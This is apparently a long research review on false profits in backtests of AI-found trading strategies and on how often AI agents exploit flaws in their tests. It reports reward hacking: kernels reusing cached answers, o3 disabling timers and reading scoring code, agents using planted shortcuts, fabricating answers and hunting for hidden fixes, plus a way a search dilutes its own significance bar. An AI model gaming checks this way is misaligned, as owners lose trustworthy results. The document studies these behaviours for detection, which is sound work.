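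Gencay left the oracle out of the trial record so that it would not distort the results of the honest strategies. Adding its score of 34.7 to the 102 trials of the language-model search would raise their spread from 0.48 to about 3.4 and the bar from 1.21 to almost 9. No honest strategy in the search could then pass, although the oracle still would.

If many candidates share a leak, the correction may reject them all. Suppose a misaligned backtester gives half of 100 candidates a score of 21 and the other half, which make the opposite bets, −21. The spread of scores is then 21, which puts the bar above 50. No candidate clears it, so a researcher relying on the test would wrongly attribute the best score to luck and leave the bug in the code.

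Gencay calls the oracle a proof by counterexample. It is intentionally extreme and does not represent the small timing errors that cause most leaks in practice. Whether a small leak passes depends only on how much it adds to the score. The misaligned trend rule described earlier is a convenient example because its true Sharpe ratio on random prices is zero for any trend length. The table assumes five years of data, and its middle column of results also assumes 100 trials with a spread of 0.5.

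| Length of trend in the misaligned rule | Score | Deflated value as the best of 100 trials | Deflated value as the only trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 days | 2.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 252 days | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.96 |

The rule with the longest trend fails when treated as the best of 100 attempts because its score is modest. A strategy without a bug would also fail if it had the same returns. The rule would have passed if the researcher had tested no others.

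### Which new data would expose a leak

Running the same program on a later period, another country's stocks or a different set of companies does not reveal a bug if the program makes the same mistake there. Computer-generated random prices can reveal it, because any reliable profit on them must come from a mistake in the program.

Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data. This rules out tuning the strategy to those months, but not necessarily look-ahead. If a researcher waits six months and then runs a program misaligned by one day on the completed price table, the program can still use the next day's prices. To exclude look-ahead, someone has to record each decision before the prices used to evaluate it exist.

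Live trading does this automatically, but it takes much longer to expose a leak when the backtest score looks ordinary than when it looks impossible. If the strategy really has no edge, the gap between its backtested and live returns reaches two standard errors after about (2 ÷ backtested Sharpe ratio)² years. This is about one trading day for a ratio of 35, six months for 2.9 and more than six years for 0.8.

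Trading on live prices with imaginary money also prevents look-ahead and puts no money at risk. It still uses a simulator to estimate the price at which each order would have filled, so errors in costs and market impact can go undetected.

New stock indexes show how large the gap between backtest and live results can be. *Stock portfolio design and backtest overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and López de Prado, 2016) cites a study of 370 indexes by researchers at the investment company Vanguard. In the backtest period, 87% of the indexes beat the American stock market, but only 51% did after launch. On average, they beat the market by 12.25% a year over a five-year backtest and trailed it by 0.26% a year over the five years after launch. The study can't separate the effect of luck from that of look-ahead, because live results are free of both.

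Checking a strategy in a separately built simulator is faster than testing it in live trading. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple trials and still get a materially different Sharpe ratio in another backtesting program. If two programs give different results for the same strategy and data, at least one has an error or an assumption that its user should know about. Matching results are weaker evidence that the programs are correct, since both may use the same faulty prices or the same present-day list of companies. In Gencay's experiment the leak was in a feature, so a second simulator would have exposed it only if its programmer had recomputed the features from past prices instead of copying them.

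### How a search can lower its own bar

The correction has a weakness when an optimiser can influence its inputs. Gencay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, applied the bar during the search. After each backtest, the program recomputed the bar from the number of trials so far and the spread of their scores, and it accepted a new strategy only if the strategy's score beat both the previous best and the current bar. At the end, the program checked the winning strategy against the final bar and reported "no certifiable discovery" if the strategy fell short.

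With this arrangement, each new trial changes the standard that the winner has to meet. Suppose the record holds N trials and the next one scores exactly the average. The sum of squared deviations stays the same but is now divided by N instead of N − 1, so the spread shrinks by a fraction of about 1/(2N). The count factor K(N), which is roughly √(2 ln N), grows by a fraction of only about 1/(2N ln N). Combining the two gives Gencay's proposition:

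change in ln(bar) ≈ −(1 ÷ 2N) × (1 − 1 ÷ ln N)

Once the record holds three or more trials, adding an average trial lowers the bar. Gencay calls this effect variance dilution. By the same arithmetic, with 100 trials on record, a new trial lowers the bar if its score is within about 0.9 standard deviations of the average and raises it if the score is further out.

One such trial makes little difference, but many do. The table starts from 100 trials with a spread of 0.5 and adds trials that score exactly the average.

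| Average trials added | K(N) | Spread | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.53 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 2.53 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| 30 | 2.62 | 0.44 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 2.77 | 0.35 | 0.98 |

The correction has the same weakness when someone applies it after the search. About a hundred extra average trials would have raised the deflated value of GPT-4.1's winning strategy from 0.86 to just over 0.95, without any change to the strategy.

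Dilution can happen without any intent to cheat. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 settings of a rule for trading PepsiCo against Coca-Cola shares. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated value of 0.423. A deflated value just under 0.5 means the bar was only slightly above 0.28. Even with twenty years of data, 901 independent worthless strategies would have set a bar above 0.7. The bar was probably low because settings of one rule on one pair of stocks earn similar returns, so their scores vary little. The strategy failed anyway, but a somewhat better score would have passed too easily.

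Gencay proposes two defences: a minimum value for the spread, fixed in advance from earlier searches, and a bar that can rise but never fall. Gencay's minimum corresponds to a spread of about 0.35, so in the example above it would take effect only after more than 100 average trials. A bar that never falls removes the benefit of dilution completely, but a milder problem remains. Once a search has an acceptable winner, adding dull candidates can protect it, because bold ones might widen the spread and raise the bar permanently.

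*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* uses the theoretical sampling error of a Sharpe ratio because most of its logged trials were not Sharpe ratios, so their spread could not be measured. This is in effect another defence, since extra average trials cannot shrink the sampling error, and they raise the bar by increasing the count. But the bar may be too low if the candidates vary by more than sampling error.

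Replacing the count by an estimate of independent trials would make the problem worse during a search. One such estimate is

effective trials = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the candidates' returns. In Gencay's searches, about 100 trials came to between 10 and 32 by this measure. The full count therefore sets a higher bar than independent trials would justify. But near-copies of existing strategies raise ρ and lower the effective count while they also shrink the spread, so both parts of the bar would fall together. Gencay uses the full count during the search and computes the effective one only afterwards.

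Gencay derived the dilution effect mathematically and then reproduced it in a stress test that replayed 12 recorded searches, inserting 30 near-average candidates after the first 30 trials. The unprotected bar fell every time, by a median of 0.18. Requiring a minimum spread reduced the median fall to 0.05, and a second defence kept the bar from falling at all. After the insertion, at least one new winner passed the unprotected bar in 4 of the 12 searches, compared with 1 of the 12 under either defence.

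A script inserted those candidates, so the stress test does not show that a language model would find the trick by itself. Gencay tested for this by showing GPT-4.1 the current bar during some searches. Near-copies made up 69% of its candidates in those searches, compared with 65% in searches that showed it only ordinary results and 64% in searches that showed it a bar that could not fall. The differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small and come from three runs of each kind.

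In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ran 53 searches of up to a hundred candidates each. In the 16 searches without a bar, the program always reported a winning strategy. Of the 37 with a bar, 36 ended with "no certifiable discovery". The one accepted strategy scored 0.58 in the evaluation window, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 1.54. One version of the program was set to stop once the bar had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. It stopped after 8 or 9 trials with the same result, for about $0.10 instead of $1.80.

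This bar is more lenient than the earlier test. A score only has to exceed it, which corresponds to a deflated value of 0.5, so GPT-4.1's earlier winner would have passed, with a score of 1.69 against a bar of 1.21. The oracle would also have passed. Gencay's searches keep such strategies out by restricting the model to tools that give it no future data.

Most of the 36 rejections were probably correct, since no selected strategy in any of the 53 searches had an evaluation score clearly above zero. But the typical interval extended about 0.9 on either side of the score, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 could easily be among those rejected. Gencay did not plant a strategy with a known, real advantage, so the experiment can't show how often the bar would reject one.

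## How often AI agents exploit flaws in their tests

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write GPU kernels and an evolutionary search improves them. The kernels, written in Nvidia's CUDA programming platform, were meant to run faster than the operations they replaced in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave figures of 381 and 147 times for two operations.

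Programmers outside the company soon reran the kernels and found that one listed at about 150 times as fast as PyTorch was really about 3 times slower. It had passed the correctness check because the test ran PyTorch's version first, which left the correct answer in GPU memory. A program that requests GPU memory without clearing it can receive a block that still holds old data. Here the new kernel received the block holding PyTorch's answer, so it could leave its work undone and the right numbers would still be in the memory that the test checked.

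Sakana had some warning of the problem. According to Halfacree's original article, it had already thrown out some early results because the system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the same problem and published its results six days before Sakana did. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR removed one result that was "way too fast" and attributed it to reused memory. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the KernelBench tasks that both teams used, now lists this kind of reuse among the common exploits.

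Sakana apologised, strengthened its tests and amended the report. In the amended version, Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user with finding the exploit and say it occurred in "a small percentage of cases". The original report listed the operation on lower triangular matrices at 147 times PyTorch's speed. The amended report lists the first working kernel for it at 0.36 times PyTorch's speed and the best later one at between 4 and 5 times. The median speed-up over all 250 tasks is 1.34 times in both versions, because a few absurdly high values barely affect a median.

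*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a revised paper from September 2025, found that many of the tasks themselves were flawed. An improved system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 when tasks with flaws were excluded. The paper lists 88 of the 200 as flawed, mostly because the PyTorch code to beat was needlessly slow. One kernel ran 51 times as fast as PyTorch code that multiplied by a diagonal matrix inefficiently. Another ran 124 times as fast on a task that applied softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1, to a list with only one number. The kernel skipped the calculation and used 1, because the result is always 1.

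Lange and colleagues count both kernels as "cheating" because the speed-ups show little about how well the system writes kernels in general, even though neither kernel copied an answer or interfered with the test. Later studies differ on whether to count such cases, which is one reason their rates vary so much.

### METR's measurements of o3

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported how often o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, reward hacked on two sets of tasks. The model did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run.

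METR suggests that the gap arose partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. In one kernel-writing task, o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a step that the timer relied on, so the kernel appeared to take almost no time.

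*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent check, reports ten runs of o3 on a task to speed up a script that trains a model. A second language model judged all ten runs to be violations. In one run, o3 wrote, "Real training is unnecessary for scoring."

Instructions had little effect on how often o3 planned to exploit a test. METR added one of four extra instructions to the prompt for a RE-Bench task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how many of o3's first responses contained such a plan. Most still did when the prompt told o3 not to cheat or to solve the task in the intended way. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real-world consequences, 14 of 20 responses contained a plan to exploit the test. With only 20 runs, the underlying rate for that prompt could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, and METR acknowledges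 that o3 may have recognised the scenario as artificial.

People who attempted METR's tasks earned more money for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who exploited a test as the models did. This comparison slightly understates how often people cheated, because they had simpler methods, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

### Tests with a planted shortcut

METR had to search its records for exploits without knowing what they would look like, whereas a researcher who plants a flaw knows where to look. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three prediction tasks, each with an optional shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but failed on hidden data. Each agent repeatedly edited a program and scored it on the public set until its time ran out.

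In one task, each row of data came from a source such as a user or a device, and the number to predict was

y = βᵀx + b + noise

Here x is a list of 50 measurements, βᵀx is a weighted sum of them that a model can learn, and b is a fixed amount that differs by source and can't be worked out from the measurements. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test set, so an agent could use the average of a source's known values, which includes b, as its prediction. Every source in the hidden data was new, so these averages were useless there.

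In another task, each row of the public test set had near-copies in the training data with the same answer. A program could find a near-copy and repeat its answer, much as a forecasting model can when a researcher draws validation days at random. In the third task, the labels were coin flips, so there was nothing to learn and an honest agent would have reported an accuracy of about 50%.

Each of seven agents attempted the tasks 180 times, across three data set sizes and two prompts. One prompt asked only for a high score, while the other also warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. Two language models then classified each final program by whether its improvement came from a shortcut. On average, they attributed the improvement to a shortcut in 57.1% of runs.

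| Agent's model | Exploit rate, plain prompt | Exploit rate, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The judges' verdicts were consistent with the programs' scores on the hidden data. In the two tasks with a numerical answer, the typical prediction error of programs judged to be exploiting the test rose by a median of 1.005 from the public to the hidden data, compared with 0.012 for the other programs. The judges could see the hidden scores, so this is only a consistency check. A third judge, from a company with no agent in the experiment, found a similar overall rate of exploitation, 59.5%.

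It is debatable whether the runs under the plain prompt were cheating. Using each user's history is sensible if you expect the same users to return, and the prompt gave no hint that the hidden data would contain only new users. The 54.0% rate under the rule is stronger evidence of cheating, since those agents had a written warning. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity as they recorded it did not help either. Among runs that recorded at least one experiment, 56.3% of those with this request used a shortcut, compared with 55.6% of those without it.

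The rate was much lower for the coin-flip task (16.3%) than for overlapping sources (82.5%) or near-copies (72.5%), partly because of the judging rules. Agents often read the test labels and used them to compare models, but the judges' instructions did not count this as reward hacking if the final program did not use the labels and scored near chance on the hidden data.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) planted opportunities to exploit flaws in a wider range of work. In one of their eight settings, a model had to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The grading code checked only that every answer was present and in the right format, so a model could score well by inventing an answer for that task. In another setting, a customer-service model had to send each customer a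 link for rating its work. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for an angry customer than for a satisfied one.

Every leading model tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least. Newer Claude models had the highest rates in *BAITBENCH*, so a model family's rank in one test is a poor predictor of its rank in another.

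Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also looked for a cause by comparing four pairs of models. The second model in each pair had been trained to reason better through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. It exploited its tests more often than the first in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase may reflect ability, because the models without this training had more trouble making progress in the complicated settings and so had less chance to exploit them.

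### Rates in longer searches

An agent that keeps improving its own code has many chances to find a flaw in its tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, followed thousands of attempts by three leading models in five setups. The agents saw their scores on one set of tests, and the researchers also scored the code on a hidden set. The share of optimisations that raised the visible score without raising the hidden one was 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, an algorithms benchmark.

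The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. A longer search can favour exploits, but selection luck would also widen the gap, and the definition does not separate the two. It counts an agent that tunes its code to the quirks of the visible tests, with no bug involved, the same as one that skips the calculation. The figures therefore measure how often an apparent improvement is false, including cases where the agent did not exploit a flaw.

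The researchers also had agents review their own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the visible score. This cut the KernelBench rate by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It didn't consistently help on ALE-Bench, and in some settings the rate went up.

### Current models

Rates for late-2026 models vary even more between tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined runs on public benchmarks, including SWEBench Pro, where agents work on existing software projects, and Terminal-Bench, where they work at a command line.

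| Developer and benchmark | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SWEBench Pro | 24.5% (Opus 4.7) | 73.5% (Fable 5) |
| OpenAI, SWEBench Pro | 1.9% (GPT-5.1) | 68.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Anthropic, Terminal-Bench | 1.5% (Opus 4.8) | 4.5% (Opus 5) |
| OpenAI, Terminal-Bench | 1.3% (GPT-5.5) | 12.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Violation rates generally rose with successive releases until GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, when they fell, most of all on SWEBench Pro. The earlier increases on SWEBench Pro are far too large to be chance, but the increase for Anthropic's models on Terminal-Bench could be, since it would result from a rise from one violation to three in 67 runs.

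Fable 5's exploit rate was 73.5% on SWEBench Pro and 1.5% on Terminal-Bench, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model. The runs also differed in whether an agent could access the internet or the project's later history, where it might find the finished fix. A newer model with a higher rate may therefore have had more opportunities to exploit flaws, a greater tendency to do so, or both.

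*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) also found that exploitation varied by benchmark. Its detector flagged most runs on one benchmark, but no agent exploited anything on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Where a test could be exploited, the models did so in different ways. In three of the four cases involving GPT models, the model ran the same method with different random starts and kept the best score. This deliberately takes advantage of luck, though a researcher who did it by hand might not consider it cheating. Claude Fable 5's exploits included reporting its score on part of a test as its score on the whole test.

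*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined whether agents did the work behind their answers. Across 97 tasks, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models reached answers without doing the work in roughly one run in eight, and OpenAI's GPT-Sol did so in half. Most of these answers were fabrications, meaning they matched the correct value but appeared in nothing the agent had read or computed. The researchers checked all 14 verdicts against Sonnet and all 49 against GPT-Sol by hand and confirmed every one. When they inserted the correct answer into runs that had looked clean, the detector flagged 36 of the 38 runs where no code had produced the value and 2 of the 45 where code had.

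An agent may also look for an exploit where none exists. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, three times each. Gui had removed all later versions of the code and blocked the internet, so the models could not get the finished fix. Nearly every model tried to find it anyway, typically after an honest attempt stalled. Some searched the project's stored history, and some went on to search the rest of the computer.

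Gui grades these attempts by how far they go beyond an engineer's normal work. The most serious grade includes listing the software installed on the machine, but that could be a reasonable step in some tasks, such as one about a package's dependencies. Some flagged commands may therefore have been legitimate. Gui attributes the rest to a habit models learned in training environments that did leak the answer. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not test it because Gui did not vary how the models were trained.

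### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Every model in Gui's experiment would have had an exploit rate of zero if only successful exploits had been counted. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from such differences in what they count.

| Source | What counts | Must it work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, HCAST | An attempt to cheat, confirmed by a reviewer | No | 0.7% of o3's runs |
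| Prasad and colleagues | A final program that relies on a shortcut | Yes | 57.1% of runs |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | A gain on visible tests but not on hidden ones | Yes | 73.8% and 46.8% of optimisations |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | An answer reached without doing the work | No | From about one run in eight to half, for the models above |
| Gui | An attempt to find the finished answer | No | Seen in nearly every model |

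The reported rate also depends on the threshold for counting a run. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a language model gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 is enough for an "attempt", which includes looking for files with the solution. An "exploit" needs 0.85, and a "successful exploit" must also earn the reward. The same runs therefore yield three rates, any of which could be quoted as the headline figure.

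Studies also differ on what counts as honest work. Gui treats a repair that the model remembers from its training as honest, because the model had that knowledge before the run began. The definition in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* could count a remembered answer as a fabrication if the agent did nothing to derive it. METR's count includes runs in which o3 tried to read answers that it wrongly believed were on the computer, though METR acknowledged that this might not be cheating.

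An agent's measured exploitation rate can double depending on which runs are counted. In *BAITBENCH*, Kimi K2.5's rate looks unusually low, at 20.8% across both prompts, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. Its rate was 46.8% in the runs where it did record experiments. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Gemini's rate is 25.8% of all runs or 36.2% of runs with a verdict, and the true rate could be as high as 54.6%.

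Planted shortcuts give cleaner measurements because the researcher knows the exploit, can offer the same one to every agent, and can confirm its effect on hidden data. But the tasks are artificial, the shortcut may be easier to find than most real flaws, and a rate of 57% depends heavily on which shortcuts the researcher chose. Ordinary benchmarks involve more realistic work, but nobody knows how many flaws the agents could have exploited or how many exploits went unnoticed. METR thinks its count may be far too low, partly because each of its two detection methods missed cases that the other found.

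For someone choosing the best of many runs, even a low rate can matter. If each run has an independent 0.7% chance of containing an exploit, the chance that at least one of a hundred runs does is

1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

Some of those exploits would fail, but one that worked could easily win.

### Whether the agent knows

Language models know what the objects in a task stand for and how people mean the task to be done. After o3 had produced one of its plans to exploit a test, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR notes that the agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had no such general knowledge about its game. Feldt's evolutionary search for braking software had no intentions and no knowledge of what an aircraft was.

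If o3 could have made the same judgement before acting, ignorance of the user's wishes doesn't explain that plan. But the question came afterwards and may have prompted the judgement, so the answer doesn't show that o3 considered those wishes and decided to ignore them. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted. METR also raises the possibility that models treat these tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

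Transcripts of the runs give more direct evidence. Prasad and colleagues had another language model read the transcripts of runs that both judges had called reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, between 88% and 100% of these transcripts showed awareness of the hacking, for example by naming the shortcut or questioning the method. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed none in 47% of its runs. Agents that recognised a shortcut did not always consider it wrong, and DeepSeek V4 Pro often described it as a successful strategy.

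An agent may find flaws faster than a blind search would, because it can read the scoring code, guess where the answers are and try several routes in one run. OpenAI says some of its own agents retrieved private grading code in July 2026. If agents find more flaws, a larger share of all candidates will be flawed. In the earlier worked example, raising that share from 5% to 50% would raise the chance of a flaw at a Sharpe ratio of 2 from 9% to 64%. The 50% is only an illustration, since none of these studies measured how often agents exploit a backtester.

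Intent has no effect on the score. A strategy that receives tomorrow's prices through a misaligned index gets the same false Sharpe ratio whether its author planned this, noticed it or had no idea. Even if the owner establishes that an agent acted in good faith, they still have to check the backtester. An agent that acted in bad faith in one run may solve the next task honestly, so its bad faith doesn't prove that its other high scores are false.

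An agent that understood which scores look suspicious could stop at a believable one, which would make the score less useful as a warning. The exploits METR found were mostly blatant, and o3 often described them openly in its code and messages. METR warns that exploits could become less obvious if developers train models by punishing the ones they detect, because the training would also reward exploits that escape detection.

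## How to trace a suspicious score to its cause

A score alone rarely shows which flaw produced it, but an owner can learn a lot by changing one thing in the backtest and rerunning it. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) does this systematically, changing a single rule while keeping everything else fixed and recording how much the score rises. Because both runs use the same prices, much of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared.

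Suppose an AI agent gives its owner a trading strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 12 over five years. Every day the strategy ranks 500 large American companies by that day's headlines. At the 4 p.m. closing price, it buys the 25 with the best news and bets against the 25 with the worst, in equal amounts, then replaces all 50 positions at the next close. It earns 0.21% a day before costs and 0.19% after, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. The owner does not yet know that the program matches headlines to prices by date, so the strategy trades at 4 p.m. on news that came out that evening. These figures are invented, but Wang measured the flaw behind them in real data.

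| What the owner changes | Mean daily profit after costs | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19% | 12 |
| Signals go to random companies | −0.02% | −1.3 |
| Every trade happens one day later | −0.02% | −1.3 |
| Trading costs 5 basis points instead of 1 | 0.11% | 7.0 |
| Trading costs 10 basis points | 0.01% | 0.6 |
| Headlines count only after publication | −0.01% | −0.6 |

### Rerunning the backtest with one change

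Comparing the strategy with an oracle takes one extra run. If the 50 profits are independent, an oracle that knows the direction of every move would score about 150 in this program, so a score of 12 is well within what is possible. But to reach 12, the strategy must pick the right direction for about 57% of its positions. The correlation of 0.021 that Wang found between a language model's headline ratings and the next day's returns corresponds to only about 51%. This gap gives the owner a reason to keep investigating but doesn't identify the cause. The check can mislead for a strategy with many positions, because the oracle's score is so high that even a large leak looks small beside it.

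Next, the owner keeps the prices, dates and position sizes but assigns each day's signals to random companies. Random signals should earn nothing before costs and, here, lose 0.02% a day after them. A single run could easily differ from the expected score of −1.3 by 0.45, but the average of 100 runs should be within about 0.1 of it. A clearly higher average would point to a fault in how the program fills orders, computes returns or charges costs.

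*Backtesting Traps* (2021) describes a backtesting fault in freqtrade, an open-source trading program. A strategy with no signals bought every hour and sold once the price had gained 1% or fallen 0.1% from its peak, and its backtest showed unbelievable profits. Hourly data give the highest and lowest price of each hour but not their order, so a program that assumes a favourable order can repeatedly sell near the top.

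In the worked case, the random signals lose as much as they should, so the program has no error that helps every strategy. The signal may still be at fault. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) shuffled a model's forecasts among stocks, and the strength of their rank correlation with returns fell from 0.015 to 0.0004. The paper takes this as a sign of genuine predictive power, though it warns that the test does not exclude every leak. A signal that contained tomorrow's prices would also lose its predictive power when shuffled.

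A strategy that only buys should be compared with random purchases rather than with zero, because random purchases also gain in a rising market. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) replaces each company in a real portfolio with a random one, keeps the dates and amounts, and compares the real portfolio's result with the results of 2,000 portfolios built this way.

The owner then delays every trade by one day, and the strategy does no better than random signals. A one-day leak would cause this drop, but so would a genuine signal that works for only a few hours. Wang measured how the prices of ten heavily covered stocks moved after earnings and guidance news released outside trading hours. By the next day's close, prices had moved 1.64% in the direction of the news, relative to the market, and 0.68 percentage points of this came in roughly the first hour. A strategy without a leak that reacted within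 minutes could also lose most of its profit if its trades were delayed by a day.

A leak can also survive the delay. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) delayed a gold-trading strategy by two days, and its Sharpe ratio fell only from 2.88 to about 2.25. A one-day leak is therefore unlikely to explain the score, but a longer one could. On random prices, a signal that gave the direction of the next 20 days' total return would have a Sharpe ratio of 2.9, even after a delay of 19 days, because the day it trades on would still be one of the 20.

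Raising the costs shows how much each trade earns. The strategy trades twice its value every day, so it breaks even at 0.21% ÷ 2, or 10.5 basis points per unit traded. If a strategy loses money at slightly higher costs, a small error in the assumed prices could explain its whole profit. Staying profitable at high costs is not evidence against a leak, because leaked information can make each trade profitable enough to cover almost any realistic cost.

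Breaking the profit down by trade reveals more here. The owner sorts the trades by company, date, size and time of headline. The 20% of trades that follow a headline published after 4 p.m. earn 101 basis points each before costs, while the other 80% earn 1. With 12,600 late-headline trades in five years, luck cannot explain the gap. In general, though, someone who sorts trades in enough ways will find a profitable group by chance, and genuine profits can also cluster around events such as earnings announcements.

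A suspected cause usually predicts more than one such pattern. In Wang's data, 39% of earnings headlines and 38% of guidance headlines came out after the close, compared with 1% of headlines about analysts' ratings. If late headlines create the false profit, it should be largest for earnings and guidance, and it was. When headlines were matched by date, 5 of 22 combinations of news type and direction predicted the next day's return with a t-statistic of 2 or more, but none did when the test used correct times and traded at the next open.

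Correcting the headline times removes the profit in the worked case. Trading at the next morning's open would also remove nearly all of it, even with the times still wrong, because prices have reacted by then. An owner who measured the effect of each correction separately and added the two would count the same false profit twice. *When Alpha Disappears* changes one rule at a time and does not measure such interactions.

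### Changing the future

A more direct test for look-ahead is to alter the data after some moment and check that every earlier decision stays the same. If an earlier decision changes, later data must have influenced it. Unlike the delay test, this one does not penalize a legitimate signal for being fast.

Wang tried the method on 12 recorded runs of trading agents, with four kinds of planted leak: headlines matched by date, the next day's returns added to the prompt, headlines timestamped four hours early, and one headline in twenty dated three days early. The program replaced all prices and headlines after a cut-off day with random ones, and did this at three cut-offs per run. It caught 36 of the 48 leaks. The 12 it missed were all one-day leaks in the 2026 runs. The agents traded only every fifth day, and none of the 2026 cut-offs fell on a trading decision.

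Three cut-offs placed without regard to the schedule would all miss the decision days about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), so this was not especially bad luck. When Wang moved each cut-off to the nearest decision day, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms in 24 replays of the program without leaks.

The time of day of the cut-off matters too. In the worked case, the owner has to alter everything after 4 p.m. If the cut-off is midnight, the evening's headlines stay the same, so the decisions do not change and the strategy passes the test.

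*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) applies two versions of the test to trading formulas that a language model writes. One changes the later rows of a table of random prices, and the other deletes them. The earlier outputs must stay the same in both. These tests can expose a mistake that is easy to miss when reading code. If a formula looks up the price 200 days before day 50, it computes the row number −150, which in the Python library NumPy means the 150th row from the end. The formula then uses prices from the far future, and no error message appears.

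Reading the code is a useful supplement but produces many false alarms. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) scanned 3,897 trading formulas for places that read data too early and flagged 627. After tracing where each value came from, the researchers cleared 417. The other 210 all came from one model, whose code read the day's closing price when it checked whether a stock could trade. The paper treats a clean scan as necessary but not sufficient, since the scan cannot detect some ways of reaching data.

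Tests with altered data are similarly limited, because they can reveal only leaks that pass through the data the owner altered, on the dates tested. They would miss leaks from a list of today's surviving companies or a language model's memory of the period. freqtrade has a built-in command that reruns the backtest for each entry and exit, but according to a copy of its documentation at Code Climate, the command can check only the trades it calculates. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) proves more generally that if data values can affect when other data become available, no program can decide for every trading system whether it is free of look-ahead. A search can eventually find any leak, but failing to find one does not prove that the system has none.

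### Rebuilding the result and trading it

If the cause is still unclear, someone can rebuild the strategy in separate code. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs. All five agreed exactly until trading costs were included, and then their total returns differed by up to 3.71%. The comparison exposed a default setting that divides the commission by 100 in Backtrader, a widely used library. A user who entered 18 basis points paid 0.18, and the results still looked plausible. Another program, NautilusTrader, stopped after 62 of 1,258 trading days without an error message.

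The exact agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers repaired Backtrader and left out three other programs before the comparison. It still shows that separate programs can match closely enough for a difference between them to be informative.

To locate an error, the owner compares the two programs stage by stage, from prices to signals to orders to returns, and looks for the earliest difference. Some differences are harmless. rustybt's *investigation guide*, written for another backtesting library, gives the example of moving averages that differ by about one part in a million because the programs store numbers differently. A difference does need an explanation when, as in another of the guide's examples, one program signals a purchase and the other does not.

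A rebuild of the worked case would score 12 again if it started from the same table of dated headlines, so the second programmer has to go back to the original publication times. Prices need a similar check. *Unanimously Bullish* compares its recorded prices with an independent source for the same day and for the previous trading day, so a table that is off by one day would match the wrong date.

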